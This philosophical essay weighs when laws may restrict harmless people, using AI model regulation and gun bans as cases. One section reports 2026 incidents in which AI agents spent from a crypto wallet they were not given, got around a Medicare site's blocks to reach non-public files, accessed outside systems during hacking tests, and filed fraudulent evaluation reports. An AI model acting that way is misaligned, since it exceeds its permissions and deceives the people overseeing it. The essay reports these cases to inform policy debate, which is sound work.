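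Owen is the difficult case on any theory of involvement. His model helps rural clinics, so its core function is plainly not to do harm. He may suspect that a few people who download it have bad intentions, but he does not know who they are or what they plan. A shopkeeper who sells hammers is in much the same position, and hardly anyone thinks he shares the blame for an assault committed with one.

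Ferzan thinks von Hirsch and Simester define responsibility for other people's crimes too narrowly. Advising a murderer may be enough to involve someone in the murder, but von Hirsch and Simester have not shown that nothing less is enough. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who denies that anyone has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night for cigarettes. Anyone who attacks the jogger is responsible for the attack, but the person who sent the jogger has also done something wrong. Ferzan would ask whether someone had a good enough reason for creating the risk, even if the risk is that somebody else will choose to do evil.

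This test suits Owen better. He has to weigh the good his model does in clinics against the help it might give an attacker, and the answer depends on how capable the model is. But the test doesn't change Marta's or Dewi's position, because neither of them gives an attacker any help that would need a justification. Ferzan describes a well-trained gun owner who lives alone and is never around children. A law restricting her gun ownership stops her from doing something justifiable because others might do wrong.

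Fair imputation also restrains lawmakers less than it seems to. *Prohibiting Remote Harms* (ten Voorde 2014) observes that the principle can be used to argue for more offences as well as fewer. A legislature could require everyone who holds model weights to protect them from theft, and the law would then hold Marta responsible for a theft from her laboratory.

### Rules that need not blame anyone

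Much of the fairness objection concerns punishment and blame, which many legal rules don't involve. Duff and Marshall distinguish regulating conduct from criminalising it. A government that requires drivers to carry a licence is not accusing anyone of bad driving. It only needs to show that the rule prevents harm and does not burden people unreasonably.

They describe how a government might arrive at such a rule. It first urges people to drive carefully, but some ignore the advice and others honestly disagree about what careful driving is. It then publishes recommended speeds, which drivers disregard because they overrate their own skill. So it sets binding limits, knowing that some excellent drivers could safely exceed them. An exception for anyone who can drive fast safely would attract the drivers who wrongly think they can. The government could offer a test for exemptions, but somebody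 would have to pay for it, and a skilled driver who sped without taking the test would still break the rules without endangering anyone.

The honest reason to give the excellent driver for keeping to the speed limit is that the state needs a common limit to make other people drive safely. Duff and Marshall think she should accept this if the burden on her is not too heavy. They add that once a fair common rule exists, breaking it wrongs her fellow citizens even if she puts nobody at risk. The state may therefore have reason to punish her for breaking the rule, not for anyone else's dangerous driving.

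This answers much of the fairness objection, but it also limits how severely a state may punish rule-breakers. German law allows up to one year in prison for driving while unfit through drink and up to five if the driver endangers someone. Someone who has only broken a common rule should not be sentenced for a danger that nobody has proved. Breaking a rule designed to prevent catastrophe is presumably worse than breaking a speed limit, but twenty years in prison, the maximum under the Sanders bill, is still very hard to defend for someone like Marta, whose only offence would be breaking the rule.

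Ferzan doubts that harmless rule-breakers always do wrong. Her example is a driver who runs a red light at noon when he can see for miles and nobody is there. She argues that the state may have been right to pass the law and still have no justification for punishing a driver it knows was safe. She treats a driver who weaves through traffic at 100 miles an hour differently, because he may undermine the speed limit for everyone else even if he is skilled enough to drive that way safely. A company that openly ignored a compute cap would resemble the fast driver, since its rivals would have a reason to ignore the cap too. Marta, experimenting quietly on an isolated machine, is more like the driver at the red light.

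Duff and Marshall's argument also rests on what citizens owe one another. They extend it to foreigners inside the country, who are bound as guests. Dewi, who lives in Surabaya, is neither a citizen of the United States nor a guest there. An American rule could cut off her access even though no one has accused her of anything, but she has no civic duty to accept it. If she has a reason to accept it, it must be that the misuse threatens people everywhere, including her.

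Another reason driving rules are easy to accept is that careful drivers still get to drive. The analogy therefore supports requiring a licence to run a powerful model, or limiting how people run it, much better than it supports a ban.

### One malicious operator in ten thousand

How much a rule may reasonably burden harmless people depends partly on how much harm it prevents. Feinberg's *Harm to Others* discusses this problem, using handguns as one example. Most owners never shoot anybody, but if enough people own handguns, a fairly predictable number of deaths will follow, and nobody can say beforehand which owners will cause them. If lawmakers can separate the dangerous from the harmless at reasonable cost, as a driving test tries to do, they can license the harmless. Otherwise, they must choose between allowing everyone and forbidding everyone, and compare the harm a ban would prevent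 with what harmless owners would lose.

Von Hirsch and Simester distrust this kind of weighing, but an example with invented numbers shows what the result depends on.

Suppose 10,000 people want to run a powerful model on their own hardware. One of them wants to kill with it and will succeed if he tries. Murder remains a crime under every policy, and fear of prison deters him half the time. A licensing scheme keeps the model from him four times in five, but examiners also wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the honest applicants. A ban keeps it from him only nine times in ten, because he may still find a smuggled copy.

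| Policy | Honest people who lose the model | Expected deaths if the attack kills one | Expected deaths if it kills a thousand | Chance of an attack if he has no fear of prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment after the fact | 0 | 0.5 | 500 | 100% |
| Licence | about 200 | 0.1 | 100 | 20% |
| Ban | 9,999 | 0.05 | 50 | 10% |

If the attack would kill one person, the ban is very hard to justify. Compared with the licence, it takes the model from another 9,800 or so honest people and saves one-twentieth of a life. At that rate, about 196,000 people would have to give up the model to save one person. Few of us would ban kitchen knives at the same rate. The choice between the licence and simple punishment is closer. The licence saves two-fifths of a life, but it wrongly refuses 200 people and requires everybody else to undergo an examination.

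If the attack would kill a thousand people, punishment alone is inadequate, since the licence saves 400 lives. The ban saves another 50, or one life for every 196 honest people who lose access to the model. Many people would think the ban justified if the model were only a convenience, but they might not if the operators were clinics like Owen's customers and the model saved more than 50 of their patients.

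The choice between a licence and a ban depends heavily on how well examiners can detect a malicious applicant, who will lie to them. If they catch him only one time in five, the licence still leaves 400 expected deaths from the larger attack, and the ban's advantage grows from 50 lives to 350. The ban may also fail to stop him. If copies of the weights are already circulating, he may carry on as before while the 9,999 harmless people obey.

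Punishment deters a person only if he expects to survive and believes there will still be police and courts. Someone who wants to bring down civilisation expects neither, so the threat of prison won't deter him, even when it is used to enforce a licence or a ban. Mill's register would be useless too, because nobody would be left to consult it after the catastrophe.

The comparison also depends on how likely such an attack is to succeed. If an attempt to kill all eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of success, each attempt carries 8,000 expected deaths, and the ban saves 800 more expected lives than the licence, sixteen times its advantage in the thousand-death case. If the chance is one in a billion, the ban's advantage is less than one expected life. The decision to deprive 9,999 honest people of the model would therefore depend on a probability too small for anyone to measure.

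Baker insists on fairness to people uninvolved in a crime, but even he would let necessity override it to prevent extraordinarily grave harm. He denies that the petty disorder targeted by broken-windows policing is close to that grave. Mass death clearly is, so in the worst cases the remaining question is whether the restriction is necessary. A state would need some evidence that an attack on that scale is possible and that nothing milder would stop it.

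A ban on running the model may not be strict enough to pass that test. In the example it still fails one time in ten, which would be unacceptable if the attack were likely to succeed. The state would do better to prevent anyone from training the model. Officials would then have to police only a few companies instead of 10,000 people, though the honest people among those 10,000 would still go without the model.

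## Endangering others without meaning to

A developer who unintentionally creates risk cannot object that a restriction burdens her because of a stranger's crime, since at least part of the danger comes from her own work. This argument involves no accusation of bad motives, but it requires evidence that well-meaning people fail to control what they build, and an account of when creating a risk wrongs the people exposed to it.

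### Accidents at careful organisations

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models did things their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission, then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned".

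Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, on how training can produce such behaviour. A scoring program rewards a model for completing a task. If the program doesn't detect cheating, it still gives the reward, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. A developer can therefore reinforce cheating that she would have penalised if she had noticed it.

Another OpenAI model broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicines. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the site repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. It first got in on 18 June. OpenAI noticed in August and emailed the agency on 10 September, at a public address that staff checked once a day. The company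 found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government had also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will examine why.

Even safety testing can cause accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real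 people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These cases are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody reported any deaths, and the hacking exercises ran without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. OpenAI also warned that its first published cases were not evidence of how often models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. But the cases show that companies with large security teams can lose control of a model and fail to notice. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it weeks later, according to Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026).

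METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has looked more directly at the risk of catastrophe by reviewing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In that report, published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have undetected misalignment that was severe and widespread, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed for METR that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report.

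If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, there is less reason to expect more capable models to be safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

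This matters most for companies that run very capable agents connected to the internet. It matters less for Marta, whose models are less capable than the companies' best, though Anthropic's configuration mistake should worry her. Her machine could be online when she believes it isn't, so she would do well to remove the network hardware instead of relying on a setting. Owen cannot take any such precaution once he has published his weights. Dewi only sends load calculations to a company's servers, so the company has to keep the model under control.

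### When a risk wrongs someone

Suppose that while you sleep, a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims the gun at your head and pulls the trigger. The gun clicks, he leaves, and you never find out. Almost everyone would say that he wronged you, even though he left you no worse off.

Claire Finkelstein, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that the exposure itself harmed you, because people have an interest in not being at risk. Critics object that if the gun had gone off, it would seem strange to say you suffered two harms, death and the risk of death. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, instead compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if you never step on the trap, you can no longer take that path safely, so whoever laid it has narrowed your options.

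Oberdiek's explanation of how the gunman wronged you also applies to a careful developer, since a trap takes away a safe path whether or not the person who left it meant any harm. The gunman may also have wronged you by treating your life with contempt, but that explanation doesn't extend to a developer who has no contempt for anyone.

Not every risk wrongs the person exposed to it. For example, a sober driver who passes your house puts you in slight danger, but you have no complaint against her.

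### Nozick's dilemma

Nozick set out the difficulty in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. People have rights against being killed or injured, but a theory of rights does not specify how likely an action must be to kill or injure someone before it violates those rights. If any chance counts as a violation, nobody may drive, fly over a house or light a gas stove in a block of flats. If only a high chance counts, people may do things that would probably go well but could kill thousands.

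A limit on the risk of each act is no use if people can divide a large risk into many small ones. Suppose the law permits any act with no more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. A man could build a revolver with a million chambers, load one, and repeatedly pull the trigger at passers-by, spinning the cylinder before each pull. Each pull would be within the limit, but after a million pulls the chance that he had killed someone would be 63 per cent.

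Nozick considered forbidding an act when the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity reaches a fixed value, so that worse harms have a stricter limit on probability. He saw that this would not suit a theory of strict rights. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed value could be no higher than the loss of a penny. If we value a life at ten million dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of death already comes to one cent, and the rule would again forbid ordinary activities.

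His own solution was to let people prohibit some risky acts if they compensate anyone the prohibition disadvantages. This does not settle which risks are serious enough to prohibit.

### How much risk is too much?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in the back of a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but has a one per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, so you refuse.

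Häggström thinks the head of a company about to release a powerful model has even more reason to hold back than the taxi driver, who at least asked his passengers first. A new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill far more people, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, since crossing a street is more dangerous. But there must be a limit to the risk a person would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept to continue developing AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, because humanity faces other threats to its survival and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure for his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit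 percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

A limit of this kind has to apply to the total risk from all models. If a regulator allowed a 2 per cent chance of extinction from each new model, and the risks were independent, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Aaronson avoids this mistake because his figure covers AI development as a whole, but a regulator who approved models one at a time could easily make it.

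### Counting expected deaths

Multiplying probability by harm lets us compare an unlikely disaster with more familiar dangers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives the world's population as 8.3 billion. If a developer's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 830,000, about the population of San Francisco.

A risk of extinction from AI differs from the risk of dying on the roads, even if the two are about the same size for each person. The average American has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the roads in any given year, and few people think this is a reason to ban cars. Road deaths happen separately, so the survivors can look after the injured and build safer roads, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Most people also get some use from the roads, while many of those endangered by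 an AI system might get nothing from it.

The calculation is a good reason to doubt that a system must be safe enough if it is 99.99 per cent safe. It does not settle whether a state should stop the developer, because it leaves out the lives her system might save and what her rivals would do. If another company would build the same system a month later with the same risk, stopping her alone would save almost nobody. The probability is also an assumption, since there are no past extinctions from which to calculate it.

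Häggström gives such calculations serious weight but does not think they settle the matter on their own. A large enough harm can outweigh almost anything, however improbable the harm is, a problem philosophers associate with Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10¹⁶ people may yet live on Earth, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing all those lives comes to a trillion expected lives lost. Häggström has some sympathy with this reasoning, but he considers it an impractical detour because enough is already at stake for the people alive now.

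### A hundred careful developers

If a hundred developers each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.999^100). Every developer could pass a test that required 99.9 per cent safety while the public faced nearly a one in ten chance of catastrophe. To hold the total risk to 0.1 per cent, a regulator would have to limit each developer's risk to about 1 in 100,000, or allow only one of them to continue.

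This result depends on the developers' accidents being independent. If all hundred developers used the same method, and it failed either for everyone or for no one, the total risk would be only 0.1 per cent. If no two accidents could happen together, it would be 10 per cent. Real developers fall between these extremes because they copy one another's methods but also make their own mistakes.

Any one of the hundred could correctly say that stopping her alone would make little difference, since it would reduce the total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the others could all say the same, so a regulator who accepted the excuse would have to accept the whole 9.5 per cent risk. This is a reason for one rule that binds all of them, even if none has been careless.

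### Fair exchange and consent

It is hard to arrive at a rule for a hundred developers by judging one act at a time. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, criticises Nozick for treating each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another. In ordinary life nearly everyone both creates risks and bears them, often from many people at once. Rabinowitz would judge a set of public rules by the overall result of complying with them, and he suggests democratic principles for deciding who may make and enforce them. Under such rules, a motorist can accept some danger from other drivers because they have to accept the same danger from her.

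Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes about risk, has proposed a similar condition, under which we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Frontier AI does not easily meet this condition, because a few companies create a risk that everybody bears. Dewi endangers no one with her load calculations, but she at least gets to use a model. A fisherman in Surabaya who has never used AI has even less reason to accept the exchange. One-sided risks are not always unfair. People who live near an airport pose no danger to the pilots overhead, yet they may have good reason to accept the flights if safety rules protect them and they can fly too. AI companies could try to share the benefits more widely, such as through cheaper medicine, but the fisherman might reasonably want a great deal in return for the risk of losing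 his life and his family.

The companies could ask people for consent, as the taxi driver did, but Häggström, drawing on Hansson, explains why informed consent is difficult to extend to large projects. In medicine, it gives a patient the right to refuse. If everyone affected by a large project had that right, a single objector could block it. If they did not, it would be misleading to say that they had given informed consent.

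Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. In 2025 he thought nothing like this existed. Even an American election that met these conditions would exclude Dewi.

### How far the danger reaches

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that who may regulate a danger should depend on how far it reaches. If a product endangers only its customers, and they know the risks, it is by default a matter between them and the company. If it might kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries may make different rules, and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, governments should handle it through international negotiations and treaties. Yudkowsky puts superintelligence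 in this last group.

The principle explains why Dewi has a legitimate interest in what an American company does. It also applies to harms far smaller than extinction. Nobody died in the Medicare breach, but it began with a company in San Francisco and ended on an Australian government website. Australians had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and under Yudkowsky's principle their government could reasonably want one.

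But whether a restriction is justified depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, as well as how far it could spread. An airline passenger can carry an infection to another continent, which gives governments a reason to cooperate on health checks but not to ban flying. People who doubt that anyone will build a dangerous superintelligence can accept Yudkowsky's principle and still say that today's chatbots mostly affect their customers.

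The principle also counts against some restrictions. Yudkowsky points out that a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere, so a ban would have to be effective everywhere. People bound by a purely national ban could therefore complain that they had given something up and were no safer. The ban's supporters might reply that it would gain time or encourage other countries to follow. Yudkowsky, however, thinks that closing down 5 per cent of AI research would only postpone everyone's death slightly.

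### Disputed probabilities and the cost of delay

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Kraus considers Yudkowsky's confidence premature, because nobody knows how hard it is to align a superhuman system, whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity, or how the world will change before anyone builds one.

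Breaking the estimate into steps can help. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh, 2025) discusses a method developed by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and identify four things that might: technical obstacles stop progress, governments ban further research, the systems turn out to have acceptable goals, or humans manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has an even chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. If each has a nine in ten chance of failing, the figure is 66 per cent. Disagreements about the individual steps therefore compound into a much larger disagreement about the result.

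Kraus hopes that visible trouble will make society more careful, and the events of 2026 lend some support to that hope. According to Forlini, OpenAI responded to its incidents by cutting its models off from the live internet during training and testing. Kraus also suggests that AI models could monitor other models for signs of malice. That seems less reassuring now, because in one of OpenAI's incidents an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

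Under the precautionary principle, governments do not have to wait until everyone agrees before acting on an uncertain risk. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version easily supports requiring incident reports or security checks. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe, which is close to what Häggström asks of developers.

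Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that halts AI development cannot show that the halt is safe, because some patients may die who would have lived if a better model had helped find a treatment sooner.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a five-year pause would halve a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction but delay treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives a year. The pause would save 415,000 expected lives and lose 500,000, so it would do more harm than good. If the original risk were 1 in 1,000, the pause would save more than four million expected lives, and the case for it would be very strong. Nobody can currently estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these two situations apart.

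Supporters of a pause can reply that extinction, unlike a pause, is irreversible, and that endangering people is usually worse than failing to rescue them. Both points have some force, but a patient's death during the pause is also irreversible. And a state that forbids medical research does more than fail to rescue people, because it stops others from rescuing them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower precautionary principle that avoids Sunstein's objection. On his version, we should guard against the worst outcome when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains we would give up, and have only alternatives that could end unacceptably. Dewi might agree that these conditions hold for her, since she could manage without next year's model, but someone waiting for a cure would care too much about the gains to agree.

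Precaution can increase the risk of the accidents it is meant to prevent, for instance if it stops research like Marta's that would have made later systems easier to control. An inspector who checked that her machines were offline could remove most of the danger and let her continue.

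## The philosophical dispute over gun bans

Most American gun owners will never shoot anybody, but a gun ban would disarm them too. Philosophers have developed the arguments about restricting harmless people more fully for guns than for almost anything else. Michael Huemer opposes a ban on private guns. Jeff McMahan, who writes on the ethics of killing, supports one, and Nicholas Dixon supports a ban on handguns. American legislators mostly debate milder laws, such as background checks and waiting periods, but a ban shows more clearly what a harmless owner could object to.

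### Huemer's case for a right

In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), Huemer starts from the presumption of liberty and looks for a reason to deny a right to own a gun, such as that owning one harms others, exposes them to excessive risk, or shows an apparent intention to do either. He thinks gun ownership does none of these things, so people have at least a prima facie right to own a gun. A gun makes murder easier, but the owner would still have to decide to commit murder. When he wrote, gun accidents killed about 0.3 per 100,000 Americans a year, a fiftieth of the rate for car accidents.

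Dixon worried about owners who lose their tempers, since arguments led to about a third of American murders in 1990 and anyone can get into an argument. Huemer replies that very few people who argue go on to kill, and that in the 75 largest American counties in 1988, more than 89 per cent of adult murderers already had an adult criminal record. If that is typical, few murderers are ordinary people who suddenly lose their tempers. It also suggests a milder rule than a ban, since gun sellers can check a buyer's criminal record.

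Huemer accepts that the total number of lives lost to guns could be a reason to override the right to own one, but he does not accept that it shows there is no such right. In *Arguing About Guns*, Bernstein gives a shorter argument for the same modest conclusion, which is that people may own a tool if owning it is not wrong in itself and there is no overriding reason to forbid it. A reader asked where this right stops, since presumably nobody has a right to own nuclear weapons. Bernstein answered that a gun, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a reasonable means for one person to defend himself or someone else.

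So far, the right to own a gun might be trivial. Huemer gives two reasons to think it is weighty. First, shooting is a way of life for many owners, and a ban would seriously interfere with their plans. Second, there are about two thousand gun owners for every annual gun death, so even a moderate loss to each owner would add up to a large total. But he relies mainly on self-defence.

### The accomplice

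Huemer imagines a killer who breaks into a house where two people are staying. One of them, the accomplice, holds the other down while the killer stabs him to death. Holding someone down for a few moments is usually a minor wrong, but here it is close to murder. Huemer says this is because the accomplice prevented the victim from defending himself.

In a second version, the victim keeps a gun by the bed and would have saved himself with it, but the accomplice takes it away and the killer stabs him. Huemer thinks taking the gun is about as bad as holding the victim down. He then compares the accomplice to a state that confiscates guns, knowing that criminals will later kill or injure some former owners who could otherwise have fought them off.

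One difference is that the accomplice knows whom he is leaving defenceless, whereas the state doesn't. Huemer replies with a third case, in which a man ties up a family of five where wolves roam, expecting the wolves to eat one or two of them, and they eat the mother. Not knowing which of them would die does not excuse the man. Another difference is that gun owners would have time to find other protection before a ban took effect. Huemer agrees that this makes the ban less wrong, but cites survey data suggesting that other methods of self-protection work less well.

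### Why modest benefits would not be enough

Huemer next argues that a ban would have to save many times as many lives as it cost. In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to murder one person, even to prevent several other killings.
2. Violating people's right of self-defence, when one of them will predictably die as a result, is morally comparable to murder.
3. So it is wrong to do that, even to prevent several killings.
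4. If so, it is also wrong to do it on a larger scale, causing many deaths to prevent several times as many.
5. A gun ban would violate many people's right of self-defence, and some of them would predictably die.
6. So a gun ban is wrong even if it prevents several times as many killings as it contributes to.

He supports the first step with a familiar example. A judge knows that the defendant is innocent, but also that an acquittal will start riots in which several people will die. Most people think the judge must acquit. But Huemer doesn't think such rights are absolute. In *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* (2016), he allows that murdering one innocent person might "perhaps" be permissible to prevent a thousand murders. His threshold therefore lies in the wide range between several lives and a thousand.

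Anyone who judges actions only by their total effects will reject step 1. People who accept step 1 may still doubt step 2, because the judge who convicts uses an innocent man's death to calm a crowd, while a state that bans guns gains nothing from the deaths of people who could have defended themselves. Crummett and Swenson reject Huemer's conclusion in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), but they do not rely on this difference, because taking a gun from someone under attack seems very wrong whatever the motive.

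It may matter more than they allow. Speed bumps protect children but also slow ambulances. If a city's speed bumps saved five people for every patient who died because of the delay, hardly anyone would compare the council to a murderer. Huemer could answer that the council is only altering its own road, whereas the police would have to take the gun from its owner. That is a fair point, but it means that part of what is wrong with a ban is the intrusion on the owner, which alone is much less serious than murder.

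### If a ban makes everyone safer

McMahan objects that the accomplice in Huemer's example disarms only the victim. In *A Challenge to Gun Rights* (2015), he says we should instead imagine a third party who disarms both the aggressor and the victim, and then protects the victim. McMahan thinks the right of self-defence derives from a more basic right to physical security, and that a ban does not violate this basic right if it makes people more secure by reducing how often they would need a gun.

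McMahan's test case is prison. Prisoners live among violent people, and guards cannot always reach them in time, yet the state denies prisoners guns. He thinks this violates nobody's right of self-defence if each prisoner can expect to be safer when guards protect them and no prisoner has a gun than when every prisoner has one.

In *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*, Buchanan and Stell reply that prisons differ from the rest of society. Prison authorities control what comes in and have a legal duty to look after inmates. Outside prison, a ban would create a black market, and law-abiding people would give up their guns while others kept theirs. In their view, McMahan has shown at most that people would be safer with a fully effective ban and fully effective police protection.

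American law makes the second condition hard to meet. Huemer describes the case of Ruth Bunnell, who called the San Jose police in 1972 to say that her estranged husband was on his way to murder her. The police told her to call back when he arrived. He came 45 minutes later and stabbed her to death. Her estate sued the city, but the courts held that the city had no duty to protect her. McMahan's third party disarms the victim and then protects her, but the city had not promised to protect Bunnell.

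An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a country of ten million people bans guns, and the yearly risk of being killed falls from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Officials have no information that would justify a different estimate for any particular citizen. But 20,000 people are in special danger, for example from a violent former husband, and losing their guns doubles their risk.

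| Group | People | Killed each year without the ban | Killed each year with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| In special danger | 20,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,980,000 | 450 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 500 | 300 |

If we assume for simplicity that the ban saves nobody in the first group and causes no deaths in the second, it prevents 250 killings and causes 50.

Dixon and McMahan would approve of this ban. As far as the state can tell, it has cut each citizen's risk by two-fifths. In their view, the point of a right of self-defence is security, so the ban wrongs nobody, and the 200 lives it saves overall are enough to justify it. Dixon adds that gun crimes violate rights too, so a state that allows guns is also responsible for rights violations.

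### Huemer's answer

Huemer's *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (2019) describes a woman trying to protect herself from a former husband who has beaten her before and outweighs her by 70 pounds. Disarming him as well does not help her, since he doesn't need a gun to kill her. For a woman in such danger, the ban in the example raises the risk from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200. The ban prevents five killings for each one it causes, but it is still wrong by Huemer's argument, which holds that a ban is wrong even if it prevents several times as many killings as it causes.

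He also rejects Dixon's point about gun crimes. The judge in the riot case must acquit the innocent man even though the rioters would violate more rights than a conviction would. A state's special duty to protect its citizens does not change this. A lifeguard may have to take risks that other people need not take, but he may not force bystanders into dangerous water to help him.

That leaves the claim that the state wrongs nobody because it doesn't know whom it will harm. Huemer calls this the Ignorance Defense and answers it with a variation on the riot case. A sheriff can prevent the riots by faking evidence against the owner of a car with a certain number plate. He knows that one of the villagers owns the car, but not which one. If the riots would kill five of a thousand villagers and only one would go to prison, the framing lowers every villager's chance of serious harm. Huemer thinks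 framing the unknown owner is as wrong as framing someone the sheriff knows. He says it would be odd if the sheriff violated a right only once he had learned the owner's name.

### Wishing everyone well

Crummett and Swenson agree with Huemer that a ban can make some people less safe, but they think ignorance can still matter. They build on Caspar Hare's argument in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that it is fine to do what has the best expected outcome for everybody.

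In a thought experiment, five closed suitcases are on a railway track and a sixth is on a footbridge above it. One of the six contains a person, but you do not know which. A runaway trolley will hit the five unless you stop it by pushing the sixth off the bridge. You should push, because this raises the person's chance of surviving from one in six to five in six.

Now suppose there are six such tracks, each with one person in one of its suitcases. You know that five of the people are on the tracks and one is on a bridge, but you don't know which one. Pushing is right at each track, whatever you do at the others, so it seems right to push at all six, which will certainly kill one person and save five. Crummett and Swenson conclude that an action does not generally violate anyone's right to security if, given what you know, it gives each person the best chance of staying safe.

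Huemer's wolf case does not meet this condition, because being tied up made nobody in the family safer. The ban in the example does meet it, because officials can truthfully tell each citizen that, on the information they have, her risk has fallen from 5 to 3 in 100,000. Crummett and Swenson would therefore say that the ban violates no one's right to security and that it need not save many times as many people as die because of it.

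They don't support disarming everyone. They want exemptions, where feasible, for people who can show they are in special danger, and they cite the philosopher David DeGrazia's proposal to license handguns to people who have a particular need for self-defence and pass a demanding safety course. In the example, if all 20,000 people in special danger could prove their need, and their guns caused no other deaths, the yearly total would fall from 300 to 250. If only half could, and they were typical of the group, it would fall to 275. The state may use its ignorance of who is in special danger to justify disarming only the people it still cannot identify.

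In the suitcase case, each push improves the chances of the person it affects, but taking away a woman's gun does not protect her from crime. She becomes safer because the state disarms other people, and she would be safest if it disarmed everyone except her. Crummett and Swenson respond to this problem with another case. Abby and Bob are each under attack, and each is about to receive the wrong gun. If we do nothing, each has a 25 per cent chance of survival, and if we swap the guns, each has 75 per cent. Abby would have a 90 per cent chance if she received both guns, but Bob would then have only 5 per cent. We should swap the guns, and Abby cannot complain that we refused her an unfair advantage. Similarly, a gun owner cannot demand that the state disarm everyone but her.

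Crummett and Swenson also suggest that taking away a gun may make its owner safer by preventing suicide. Far more Americans kill themselves with guns than are murdered by any means, many attempts are impulsive, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. Huemer had left suicides out of the calculation, partly because he doubts that a liberal state may restrict guns to protect people from themselves. Crummett and Swenson reply that many suicides result from illness or temporary troubles and are not carefully considered choices. This seems right about many suicides, but protecting people from themselves is a different justification from protecting them from others. A woman who asks for protection from her husband may reasonably resent an official who says he is protecting her from herself.

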